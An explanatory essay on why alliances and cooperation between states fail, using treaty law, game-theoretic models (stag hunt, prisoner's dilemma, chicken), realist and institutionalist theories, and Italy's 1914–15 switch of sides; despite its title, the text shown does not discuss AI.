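# Why cooperation between states breaks down, and what AI may change

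## Promises without an enforcer

States cooperate by making promises to one another. An alliance is a formal promise to give specified help, usually military, in specified circumstances. A coalition is a looser arrangement in which states act together for a particular purpose, such as a war, with or without a treaty. Both often fail. In a hypothetical case, three states, A, B and C, agree to share the cost of containing a stronger rival, but in the third year the cost doubles and the rival offers C a separate deal.

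The three have no authority above them that could make C keep its word. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, which here does not mean chaos. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Oye (1985) wrote that states "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises", since they cannot hand final control over their conduct to anyone else. He also observed that governments often do bind themselves to courses that benefit them all. Fang and Ramsay, in *The Dynamics of Alliances in Anarchy*, conclude that an agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do. Failing to do one's agreed part is called defection. C can defect by withdrawing openly, quietly paying less or taking the rival's deal.

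### What a treaty's legal force adds

The treaty does bind C in law. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) makes every treaty in force binding and requires the parties to perform it in good faith. The Convention also restricts exit. A state may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

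Article 60's remedy for breach is much weaker than the duty to comply. If C repudiates the treaty, or violates a provision essential to its purpose, A and B may jointly suspend or end it, either toward C alone or among all three. Doing so frees A and B from their own promises but does not make C contribute its share.

A could also sue in the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, but only if C has consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, count 74 states that have consented in advance to legal disputes with other states that have done the same. Hundreds of treaties also contain clauses that send disputes to the Court. If A wins and C ignores the judgment, Article 94 of the United Nations Charter lets A turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". The Council has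 never acted to enforce a judgment, and any of its five permanent members can veto an attempt.

States still comply with most of the Court's judgments. By one count that Garay and colleagues cite, they fully complied with 80 percent of decisions between 1946 and 1987, and with 60 percent from then until 2004. Compliance is worse for provisional measures, the binding orders that the Court issues while a case is still running. It stood at around half in 2023 and was falling as the Court took on more contentious cases. Russia largely ignored an order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Israel largely ignored one to halt its offensive in Rafah. So law has some influence on states even when no one can enforce it. But these figures come from disputes in which the Court had jurisdiction by consent, and compliance seems weakest when the stakes are highest, as they are with military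 promises. To predict whether C will keep paying, one has to look at what C gains and loses by it.

### Mistrust, temptation and the contest over who yields

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us state those gains and losses exactly. Suppose B always pays, so only A and C have to decide. If both pay, containment is worth 7 a year to each of them. If only one pays, containment is weaker and worth 2 to each, including the one that didn't pay. If neither pays, containment fails and is worth nothing. In the first two years, paying costs 3. Each cell below gives A's net result, then C's.

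| Cost 3: stag hunt | C pays | C stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 4, 4 | −1, 2 |
| **A stops** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them hold their places, while any one of them may leave to chase a rabbit. Paying together is the best result for both states, so neither gains by cheating a partner who pays. Cooperation can still fail through mistrust, because a state that pays alone ends up at −1. If paying costs c and A believes C will pay with probability p, A averages 7p + 2(1 − p) − c by paying and 2p by stopping. A should therefore pay only if p is greater than (c − 2)/3. This threshold is one-third at a cost of 3 and two-thirds at a cost of 4, although even at the higher cost both states would do best by paying together.

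Doubt can also reinforce itself. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes a hunter who voices his suspicions. The others then expect him to defect, which makes them more willing to defect and gives him more reason to do so. Cooperation also depends heavily on how badly a state would suffer if its partner defected. A hunter who will starve without a meal today takes the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see what others did on the Continent, while Austria had strong powers around it and could not. Jervis adds that governments have a difficulty hunters lack, because leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors" to one policy.

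In the third year the cost rises to 6 and nothing else changes.

| Cost 6: prisoner's dilemma | C pays | C stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 1, 1 | −4, 2 |
| **A stops** | 2, −4 | 0, 0 |

In the story behind this game, the police question two accomplices separately, and either can go free by informing on a partner who stays silent. A has a similar incentive to stop paying, whatever C does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if C pays, and 0 instead of −4 if C does not. The same is true for C. In a single round both stop and get 0, though each would get 1 if both paid. More trust would not help, because a state that is certain its partner will pay still does better by stopping.

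Officials have reasoned this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off. The memorandum's author concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

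The game of Chicken arises when one state's effort is almost enough. For example, the cost might still be 6, but containment is worth 7 to each state if only one pays and 8 if both do.

| Cost 6, one payer nearly enough: chicken | C pays | C stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 2, 2 | 1, 7 |
| **A stops** | 7, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Here, states A and C would each rather carry the burden of containing a rival alone than let the rival loose, but would much prefer that the other carried it. A does best to carry the burden only if it thinks the chance that C will do so is below one in six. Each state may wait for the other to yield, and if both hold out too long, containment collapses, though either could have saved it. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, part of a textbook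 on world politics, gives nuclear crises as the usual example of Chicken.

The rival's offer works differently. Suppose the benefits are those in the first two tables and the offer is worth 1.5 a year to C once C stops paying. In the first year, C would have refused the offer if it trusted A, because staying brought 4 and deserting would have brought 3.5. In the third year, C gets 1 if everyone pays and 1.5 if the arrangement collapses. Game theorists call this deadlock, a situation in which at least one party prefers joint failure to joint success, so cooperation offers no common gain. A could restore a common gain by passing more than half of its own gain to C, but that would only return the two of them to the prisoner's dilemma. Political scientists call the rival's move a wedge strategy, an outsider's attempt to split a coalition by treating its members differently.

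Deadlock, where states have no common interest, is easy to overlook. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars explain with them. Oye took this as practical advice to check whether states in conflict had any common interest before asking why they failed to realise it.

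Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, makes a deeper objection to these tables. He argues that almost every attempt at cooperation involves a bargaining problem and then an enforcement problem, and that sorting cases into one small game or another hides this. States can nearly always write a treaty in many ways, and they disagree about which is best. In the example, the three had to settle what C's share was before C could cheat on it. W. W. Norton's primer itself describes the games as "more like metaphors" than accurate representations. They are still good for isolating what can go wrong, and they show how little it takes to change the problem. A rise in one price turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in anyone's character or aims.

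### Later years and more partners

A and C have so far chosen only once, but real partners choose again every year. How much the later years matter depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff n years away counts today for δⁿ of its size. If the 4 that C earned each year at the old price is due in five years, it counts as about 2.4 today when δ is 0.9 and about 0.1 when δ is 0.5. Political scientists call this weight on future payoffs the shadow of the future.

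A government may have a low δ because it is impatient or, as Oye notes, because it expects the situation to change and cut off later benefits. Leaders in a final term probably discount later benefits more heavily than leaders who expect re-election.

Repetition helps in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma because a state that defects now puts later cooperation at risk. If the state gives enough weight to future payoffs (a high enough δ), that loss can outweigh the gain from cheating. In chicken, repetition may do harm, because a driver who expects many more races has a reason not to swerve in this one, to earn a reputation that makes others swerve later.

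Promises are harder to enforce when there is a third partner. If C stops paying and A stops too in order to punish it, A also punishes B, which kept its promise. Oye sees the same difficulty in the alliances of 1914, when retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against all. When partners cannot single out a defector for punishment, free-riding, or enjoying a benefit without contributing to it, becomes attractive. Each added partner also makes it more likely that the group includes a government that gives little weight to the future or cannot tell cheating from compliance.

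### Three ways cooperation ends

Sometimes cooperation never forms. A, B and C may all want the rival contained and still spend years arguing over shares. Fearon argues that a long shadow of the future can make this worse, because a state benefits from a good share for as long as the agreement lasts and so has more reason to hold out for one. States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously. The treaties that do exist therefore tend to cover problems where the parties thought enforcement was possible, and a high rate of compliance among them would be weak evidence of how states behave in general.

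Other agreements break when a partner invokes them. The rival attacks A, and C, which has paid its share for two years, sends no troops. Scholars call this abandonment. An alliance promise is conditional, so C may look loyal for decades only because nobody has asked it to make a major sacrifice.

Cooperation can also wear away gradually when states have to keep paying for it. C pays late, then pays half, then asks for new terms and hints that it will leave if it doesn't get them. Fearon treats such renegotiation as a normal part of cooperation that recurs as circumstances or relative power change. There may be no single day on which the alliance fails, and the treaty can stay in force throughout.

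### Four explanations

Scholars have explained these failures in four main ways. According to Fang and Ramsay's summary, realists believe that states ally against a common threat and part when that threat, and with it their common interest, disappears. In Fearon's account, institutionalists argue that cooperation lasts when states expect to deal with one another again and can detect and respond to cheating, and that international institutions help create these conditions. The economic theory of alliances treats security as a benefit that all members share regardless of who pays for it, and attributes failure to each member's wish to let the others pay. Bargaining theorists point to disputes over terms, and to shifts in power that give one party a reason to reopen or break a deal that every party had preferred to no deal.

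## The view that commitments last as long as interests do

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and self-interest, think a treaty changes little. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern school, held that an alliance rests on interests its members already share and that the treaty only makes them more precise. John Mearsheimer, a later realist, calls alliances temporary marriages of convenience. The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?* traces the idea to Lord Palmerston's nineteenth-century maxim that Britain had no permanent allies, only permanent interests.

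Walt (1997), in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, argues that members of an alliance need one another less when the threat that holds them together shrinks. He measures that threat by the rival's power, nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions. This is why wartime alliances usually dissolve after victory. Alliances formed for conquest tend to dissolve fastest. Prussia's alliance with Italy in 1866 lasted a few weeks, and Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece turned on one another soon after they beat Turkey in 1913. Shared interests can also fade when one member grows so strong that it no longer needs help, or that its partners start to fear it.

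Walt also allows a role for domestic politics. Revolutionary governments rarely feel obliged to keep the old regime's promises, and elected leaders sometimes gain votes by attacking an alliance. In the 1960s Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command, and in the 1980s New Zealand's government turned away American warships when the United States would not certify that they carried no nuclear weapons. Walt observes that leaders do this more often when the strategic risk is low. France risked little because the American commitment to the rest of Europe still protected it.

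### The choice when the call comes

Governments sign a treaty at one time and decide whether to fight at another. Laird (2026), in *Alliances as Documents, Alliances as Games*, argues that what counts is whether helping is rational at the later date. Suppose the rival in our example attacks A, and A calls on C for troops. C should honour its promise if:

(rise in A's chance of survival × value to C of A's survival) − cost of helping + cost of reneging ≥ 0

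C's reasons to help include avoiding everything it would lose by reneging (breaking its promise), such as support at home or the trust of other allies.

Suppose C's troops would raise A's chance of survival by 0.3, and C values that survival at 10. C's gain from helping is 3. If its losses from helping are 2, C helps, and would have done so without a treaty. If they are 5, C helps only if it would lose at least 2 by reneging. Now suppose the losses are 2 but C values A's survival at only 5, perhaps because the rival no longer threatens C. The gain drops to 1.5, so C helps only if it would lose at least 0.5 by reneging.

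A shift in military power can have the same effect. If the rival has become so strong that C's troops would add only 0.1 to A's chances, the gain is 1, and C needs a reneging cost of at least 1 even at the low price. In a similar case that Walt describes, French victories in 1794 and 1795 convinced Spain and Prussia that fighting on was hopeless, and they left the coalition against revolutionary France.

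The answer can differ from one crisis to the next under the same treaty. Laird notes that an American decision to fight for Estonia would involve different stakes and risks from a decision to fight for the Philippines, however similar the two commitments look on paper. Rivals can exploit this by taking small steps. Suppose the rival splits its attack on A into ten parts, each worth a tenth as much to C. If C gains only 0.3 by resisting any one part and loses 2 in doing so, it resists none of them, though it would have fought over the whole. Laird sees these "salami tactics" in Chinese pressure on Taiwan and in Russian conduct around the Baltic.

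The calculation is easy to abuse, because nobody can observe how much C values A's survival. A scholar who sees C stay out of the war can always conclude that C valued it little. The realist account therefore explains a state's choice only when we can estimate its stakes beforehand.

### Abandonment, entrapment and emboldened allies

Before any attack comes, C also has to decide how firmly to back A. If C hedges, A may fear abandonment and make its own deal with the rival. If C backs A without reservation, A may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and C may end up in a war it doesn't want, a danger called entrapment. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described abandonment and entrapment as a dilemma, since a state that reduces the risk of one increases the risk of the other. If C stands firm against the rival, that may reassure A but also encourage it to be reckless.

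Snyder thought the dilemma was more severe among several great powers, as in Europe between 1904 and 1914, than between two blocs. Walt's analysis suggests this is because having more great powers gives each one more alternative partners. Western European governments in the Cold War had few plausible alternatives, so the allies could quarrel without much fear that the alliance would break up. Snyder saw this as a major reason conflict within NATO persisted.

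States try to manage the dilemma through the terms of the treaty. In his later work, Snyder expected a state that mainly feared entrapment to want a flexible or ambiguous promise, and one that mainly feared abandonment to want a firm and clear one, according to *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013). The state that needs the alliance less has more power to get the terms it wants.

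Entrapment is a form of what economists call moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gives the usual example. German support in 1914 encouraged Austria-Hungary to make humiliating demands of Serbia, even though Russia backed the Serbs. Germany gave that support partly because it feared losing its only dependable great-power ally, so fear of abandonment helped to produce entrapment.

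Benson and colleagues accept that alliances embolden their members but argue that this can prevent wars. In their model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a state, which then either gives in or fights. The state knows its own cost of fighting, but the challenger does not. An ally has promised the state a certain amount of aid if it fights, and the aid makes it willing to fight at higher costs than it would accept alone.

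In an example with our own numbers, the disputed stakes are worth 0.5. The challenger has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, and winning would give it everything, worth 1. War would also do it 0.4 of harm, so it expects to lose 0.1 by fighting. The harm to the threatened state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without aid, that state fights only if the harm would be below 0.2, and gives in the other 80 percent of the time. A threat is then worth 0.38 on average to the challenger, so it makes one. With promised aid of 0.8, the state would fight however much harm war would do it. A threat would then lead to certain war, in which the challenger expects a loss, so it makes no threat and the ally never has to provide the aid.

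But suppose the challenger's losses from war are only 0.2. It now expects a net gain of 0.1 from fighting, and no amount of aid deters it. The same promise of 0.8 raises the chance of war from one in five to a certainty, so the ally always has to give the aid it promised. Benson and colleagues show that if neither of two possible allies can deter the challenger, they are best off making no alliance. If only one can, it may promise real help to the other in return for a promise it will never need the other to keep.

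So whether an emboldened ally is dangerous depends mainly on whether the adversary would rather back down than fight. The model assumes that allies will deliver the aid they have promised, so it doesn't address the realist doubt that they will.

### Italy in 1914 and 1915

Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance since 1882. The treaty obliged each member to fight if two or more other great powers attacked one of its partners without direct provocation. If a partner felt forced to start a war against a great power that threatened it, the others owed it only benevolent neutrality. A later clause, Article 7, required Austria-Hungary and Italy to agree before either occupied territory in the Balkans, and to compensate each other for gains there.

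In July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia without consulting Italy, and then declared war. In early August Italy declared itself neutral. It argued that the duty to fight did not apply because Austria-Hungary had begun the war and had also disregarded Article 7. Germany and Austria-Hungary blamed Russia for the wider war, but Italy had the better case under the treaty's wording.

Italy's interests also favored neutrality. The British and French navies could attack its long coast and cut off its coal imports. Many Italians also wanted Trento and Trieste, which Austria-Hungary ruled. In the terms of our calculation, Italy put a low value on its ally's survival, stood to lose a lot by helping, and could refuse with little penalty because of its legal argument. Both the treaty's terms and the realist account would lead us to expect neutrality, so 1914 is poor evidence for choosing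 between them.

Italy's conduct the following spring is better evidence. Both sides offered it territory. Austria-Hungary, under German pressure, offered some of its own land, while Britain, France and Russia could offer more because the land belonged to their enemy. In the secret Treaty of London of 26 April 1915, they promised Italy Trento, Trieste and much else, and Italy promised to enter the war within a month. Italy renounced the Triple Alliance only in early May, and declared war on Austria-Hungary on 23 May.

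Italy's government again cited its ally's breach of Article 7. That might justify leaving the alliance, but it hardly explains joining the other side, which the offer of territory does explain. A calculation that compares only helping an ally with staying out would have missed this, since a state may also be able to help the enemy in return for a reward.

### Why states write promises down

If interests alone decide whether states help each other, it is hard to see why they bother with treaties. They would help only when their interests aligned, with or without a treaty. Yet governments bargain over the details of what they promise. Benson and colleagues cite the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893, in which France promised 1.3 million troops against Germany, and Russia promised 700,000 to 800,000.

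The political scientist James Morrow argues that formal promises change the consequences of reneging. His *Alliances, Credibility, and Peacetime Costs* (1994) treated alliances as signals that make intervention more likely without guaranteeing it. In 2000 he published a review article on why states write alliances down. Suh's *Alliances*, a short discussion of that article, explains how a formal promise can create audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for going back on it. In our example, C would not help at a cost of 5 if there were no penalty for reneging. A treaty that imposes a penalty of 2 is just enough to change its decision.

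An alliance can also burden its members before any war, because they give up some freedom in foreign policy and forces designed to fight together may be less able to fight alone. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls such burdens "sunk costs", which a state accepts in advance, and distinguishes them from "tying hands", in which a state suffers a penalty only if it backs down. Sunk costs make a promise more credible because a state that doesn't mean to keep it has less reason to accept them, but they don't increase the penalty for breaking it later.

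Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, combines the two in a small model. Suppose a state gains 6 if it reneges after its partner cooperates. A reliable state gains 5 from keeping the agreement, and an unreliable one gains 2, so without a penalty both renege. A penalty of 2 cuts the gain from reneging to 4, so the reliable state keeps the agreement but the unreliable one still reneges. Martin calls this a weak commitment and thinks most international institutions are of this kind. This fits with Leeds (2003), who finds in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that allies fail to keep about a quarter of their wartime commitments.

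The partner still can't tell which kind of state it is dealing with. An entry fee of 4.5 would solve the problem, because only the reliable state would still gain by joining. If the fee is below 4, the unreliable state may join as well, and if it is above 5, neither state joins.

There are good reasons to doubt that states and their leaders usually lose much by breaking commitments. Suh asks why voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise that they too had come to think unwise. He adds that states can coordinate their forces without a formal alliance, as the United States and Israel do. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues, mainly from Cold War crises, that leaders avoid commitments that would be hard to back out of because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Democracies may be an exception. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*,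 cite existing evidence that democratic leaders suffer heavily for breaking commitments. They argue that these leaders foresee this and so may prefer flexible or limited promises. If so, the treaties that would be most damaging for leaders to break may also be the ones that require the least of them.

*The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) examines a different puzzle. If a treaty is kept secret from rivals and voters, it cannot deter the rivals, and the voters cannot hold their government to it. The members of the Triple Alliance kept its text secret, so domestic audience costs probably did little to hold Italy to it.

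Realists also have to explain alliances that outlive their threat. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *American Alliances and the Long Peace* puts the average life of an alliance at about eleven years, yet NATO and several American alliances in Asia have lasted for decades beyond the Cold War. Walt suggests that a dominant member may keep an alliance going by paying more than its share, or because it fears that leaving one ally will alarm the rest. A large organisation also employs people whose careers depend on it, and its bases and joint procedures cost less to keep than to rebuild. NATO developed its bases and procedures to deal with the Soviet Union, but Walt thinks the 1991 Gulf War against Iraq could not have been fought without them.

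These explanations still rest on interests, but those interests include much more than a common enemy. If the explanations are right, an alliance's age is a poor guide to what its members would do in a war. Walt warns that an alliance "may be dead long before anyone notices". Its meetings and communiqués can continue on schedule while its members' interests diverge.

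## Rules that make cheating unprofitable

Institutionalists agree with realists that states look after themselves, but they think the terms of an agreement can make cheating unprofitable for states that will deal with each other again. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) developed this argument, and Oye applied it to security and trade a year later. When C stops paying in the third year, an institutionalist suspects a flaw in the agreement before concluding that C's interests have changed. Perhaps A would have needed two years to notice the missed payment, or could have done nothing about it.

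In Fearon's example, two rivals can leave each other's spy satellites alone if each believes that it would lose one of its own after shooting one down. Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move, did better than its competitors in Axelrod's computer tournaments, where programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Those programs had accurate information about their opponents' past moves, but governments often can't tell exactly what their rivals have done.

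### How patient a state has to be

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs. T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating a partner who cooperates. R, the reward, is what each state gets when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets when it cooperates and its partner cheats. T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. Let them be 5, 3, 1 and 0.

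Suppose both states follow a harsher rule than tit for tat. Each cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. With a discount factor of δ, the two courses open to a state are worth:

Keeping the agreement: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

Cheating now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so:

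δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With our numbers, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The threat of permanent punishment is believable because neither state gains by cooperating alone once both expect cheating. S doesn't affect the threshold because a state deciding whether to cheat assumes that its partner is still cooperating. If it doubts this, it also faces the stag hunt's problem of mistrust. Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two states that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are. It also doesn't settle the terms of cooperation, and a long future can make states bargain harder over them.

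Suppose the agreement has an upkeep cost that only complying states pay. An upkeep cost of 1 cuts R from 3 to 2 and leaves T and P unchanged. The gain from cheating today rises from 2 to 3, and the loss in each later year falls from 2 to 1, so the threshold rises to 0.75. With an upkeep cost of 1.6, R is 1.4 and the threshold is 0.9. A government whose δ is 0.8 would keep the agreement at the lower cost and break it at the higher one, even though its patience and its partner's conduct are the same in both cases.

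The game that A and C played in the third year behaves the same way. In that game, T was 2, P was 0 and R was 7 minus the cost of paying. The threshold is 0.5 at a cost of 6, 0.75 at 6.5 and 0.9 at 6.8, and at 7 no amount of patience is enough.

A steady upkeep cost does no cumulative damage in this model, because the test is the same in the tenth year as in the first, but it leaves less room for further increases. The government with a δ of 0.8 can bear an upkeep of up to 1.2. If its upkeep is now zero, it can absorb a rise of 1.2, but if its upkeep is already 1, a rise of more than 0.2 will break the agreement. With the higher upkeep, the states still want the agreement, but a smaller shock is enough to end it.

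Political uncertainty can also use up the margin. If a government weights next year at 0.95 but sees a 20% chance that the arrangement will lapse for reasons outside its control, its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which barely passes when upkeep is 1.

The formula also assumes that one round leaves the next round's payoffs roughly unchanged, which Oye considers a demanding condition. This assumption fits yearly decisions about military budgets quite well, but it fits surprise attack badly when attackers have the advantage, because the victim may be unable to retaliate.

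### When the end is in sight

Suppose A and C know that their agreement will end after ten years and that they will have no dealings afterwards. In the tenth year neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. In the ninth year each knows that the other will cheat in the tenth whatever happens, so cooperating in the ninth brings no later benefit and both cheat again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so A and C never cooperate, even if δ is close to 1.

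Oye thinks this matters less for states than for laboratory subjects, because governments rarely know which round will be the last. The logic also requires each side to be sure that the other will follow it to the end. If A thinks C might answer cooperation with cooperation, A may do better to cooperate until the last few years.

States do sometimes set a known end to their cooperation, though. A government that has given twelve months' notice of withdrawal under the Vienna Convention is still obliged to comply fully until it leaves, but its partners can no longer threaten to stop cooperating later. Unless it values its other dealings with them, it has little reason to keep complying.

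A foreseeable cost works in a similar way. Suppose two governments with a δ of 0.8 both know that upkeep will rise from 1 to 1.6 next year and stay there. Both can work out that the agreement will fail then, so complying this year won't preserve it, and each gets 5 instead of 2 by cheating now. The agreement therefore collapses a year before upkeep rises.

### Many partners and mistaken accusations

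A large group is unlikely to consist only of patient states. If each state has a 95 percent chance of being patient enough to cooperate, there is a 90 percent chance that both members of a pair are, but only a 36 percent chance that all members of a group of twenty are. Retaliating against one cheat also hurts the members that kept their promises, as with A, B and C.

The group may instead decide to carry on without punishing anyone. This spares innocent states but raises the payoff a cheater can expect. If the partners' weak response leaves C with 2.5 a year rather than 1, the threshold in the original game rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

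Smaller groups avoid some of this but have drawbacks. In the 1930s, governments that could not reach a general agreement on open trade made exclusive deals with a few partners. Oye notes that such deals yield smaller gains than a general agreement and harm the countries left out. As Britain lost markets to other countries' arrangements, it adopted more discriminatory policies of its own to secure preferential access to its empire. An embargo is even harder for a small group to manage, because a single supplier outside the group can sell the target the technology it needs.

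Governments also misread one another. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what breached the principles they had set out for détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. Washington and the European Community disputed whether support for domestic industries amounted to a hidden export subsidy. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that one state wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. If punishment is permanent, an agreement that nobody breaks has only a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years.

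Tit for tat handles such errors better but not well. If A punishes C for a breach that never happened, C retaliates the next year, and the two take turns retaliating until something interrupts them. Meanwhile, each averages 2.5 a year instead of 3.

States could agree to punish cheating for a fixed period and then resume cooperating. The more burdensome compliance is, the longer the punishment has to last. For a state with a δ of 0.9, two years are enough to deter cheating when R is 3. If the burden of compliance cuts R to 2, it takes four years, and if R falls to 1.4, only permanent punishment is enough. The most burdensome agreements therefore need the harshest punishments, which also do the most harm when a state acts on a mistake.

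Even a government that correctly identifies a breach may be unable to respond. Arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled one, and industries that compete with imports resist lower tariffs even when another country has lowered its own. Oye observes that it can be easier to win support at home for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the other side's behaviour.

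### What institutions change

International institutions can change the terms in the inequality. The table starts from the agreement with an upkeep of 1, so T is 5 and R is 2. In the first row, the partners respond weakly to cheating. In the second, they respond fully. Each later row combines the full response with one other measure.

| Measure | What it changes | Lowest yearly δ that sustains cooperation |
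|---|---|---|
| Weak response | P is 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Full reciprocity | P falls to 1 | 0.75 |
| Assets that a cheater would lose | T falls from 5 to 4 | 0.67 |
| Faster monitoring | A cheater collects T for six months, not a year | 0.56 |
| Issue linkage | P falls from 1 to −1 | 0.50 |
| Staged commitments | The next round is three months away, not a year | 0.32 |

Reciprocity depends on an agreed definition of cheating. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO limited sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet Union through a committee known as CoCom. They differed over the military value of some goods but agreed on a long list of prohibited ones. Oye argues that the list removed the need to retaliate over anything not on it. Inspections and shared data also help, because they shorten the time in which a cheater profits and reduce false accusations.

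A state can also make its own cheating less attractive. If a government stations troops on an ally's frontier, deserting the ally would put those troops at risk. This reassures the ally that it will not be abandoned, but the ally may exploit the troops' exposure, so the government faces a higher risk of entrapment, or being drawn into a conflict it does not want.

Issue linkage means punishing a breach in one area by withdrawing cooperation in another. It is most useful where cheating brings a one-time gain. Oye gives the example of a government that fears a sudden loss on its currency reserves if a partner devalues. The government has little to retaliate with in monetary policy alone, but it can threaten the partner's trade, which continues year after year. The threat works only if the partner believes it, and carrying it out would harm the punisher's trade as well. Linking issues can also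 ruin cooperation in an area where it had been going well.

Staging divides one large exchange into many small ones, so that a party gains little by cheating on any one of them. Oye, drawing on Axelrod and the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. A buyer that received all the oil at once would be strongly tempted not to pay. If the parties split the deal into ten shipments, a buyer that defaults on the first keeps three billion dollars' worth of oil but loses the other nine shipments. The final shipment still has the last-round problem, but the problem is smaller if that shipment is small or the parties expect further business. Governments can divide arms reductions or a withdrawal from disputed territory in the same way. Small steps can also help an aggressor, whose salami tactics keep each step too small to be worth resisting.

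An escape clause can keep a state in an agreement through a year when compliance is unusually burdensome. Suppose R falls from its normal 3 to −1 for one year, so that cheating gains 6. For a state with a δ of 0.7, future cooperation is worth about 4.7 today, so it would break the agreement for good. An escape clause could let it skip compliance that year if it pays its partners 3 in compensation. It would pay, since 3 is less than the 4.7 it would lose by leaving. Breaking the agreement would now gain it only the fee it avoids, instead of T − R. In a normal year it would still comply, because skipping would gain it only 2, which is less than the fee. If the fee is below 2, states will use the clause even in normal years, and if it is above 4.7, they will leave in a bad year instead of paying.

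These results are fairly strong evidence that design matters, but they don't show that states can always get a good design. Oye concedes that creating and running such institutions takes a lot of cooperation, which limits how many problems they can solve. States that trust each other too little to cooperate may also refuse the inspectors who would let them cooperate without trust.

### When a partner's gain is a threat

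So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misread the realist view of anarchy by assuming this. Where no authority protects states from one another, a partner that gains more today may use the difference as military or bargaining power tomorrow. Grieco wrote a state's utility as:

U = V − k(W − V)

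V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, which is above zero, measures how much the gap matters to it.

Suppose a deal would give A a gain of 5 and C a gain of 2, compared with no deal. If C gives weight k to the gap between their gains, it values the deal at 2 − 3k and refuses when k is more than two-thirds. The game is then deadlock, and neither monitoring nor patience can produce a deal. Even an equal deal is harder to sustain, because cheating now brings a lead as well as a payoff. With k at 1, a cheater who gets 5 while its partner gets 0 values that outcome at 10, and the threshold in the original game rises from 0.5 to 0.78. This rise assumes that states enjoy a lead as much as they dislike falling behind. If they only fear falling behind, the threshold for an equal deal stays at 0.5.

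Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two states but showed that they matter much less among several. As a simplified example, suppose A and C are among ten states, and C compares its gain with the average gain of the other nine. If A gains 5 and the other eight gain nothing, that average is about 0.6. C's gain of 2 puts it ahead, so it accepts the deal at any value of k. Two states that refuse to cooperate may both fall behind others that do. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape cooperation when a few states dominate. The example also assumes that outsiders get nothing, which is false when the deal produces something that everyone enjoys.

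In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) models states that care only about their own gains but may later be able to use force against each other. A partner's larger gain is dangerous if war would do the attacker little enough harm to be a real option, and cooperation may then fail. If war would do too much harm to be worth starting, the same states can largely ignore the gap. Concern about relative gains therefore depends on the situation and can come and go without any change in what states want.

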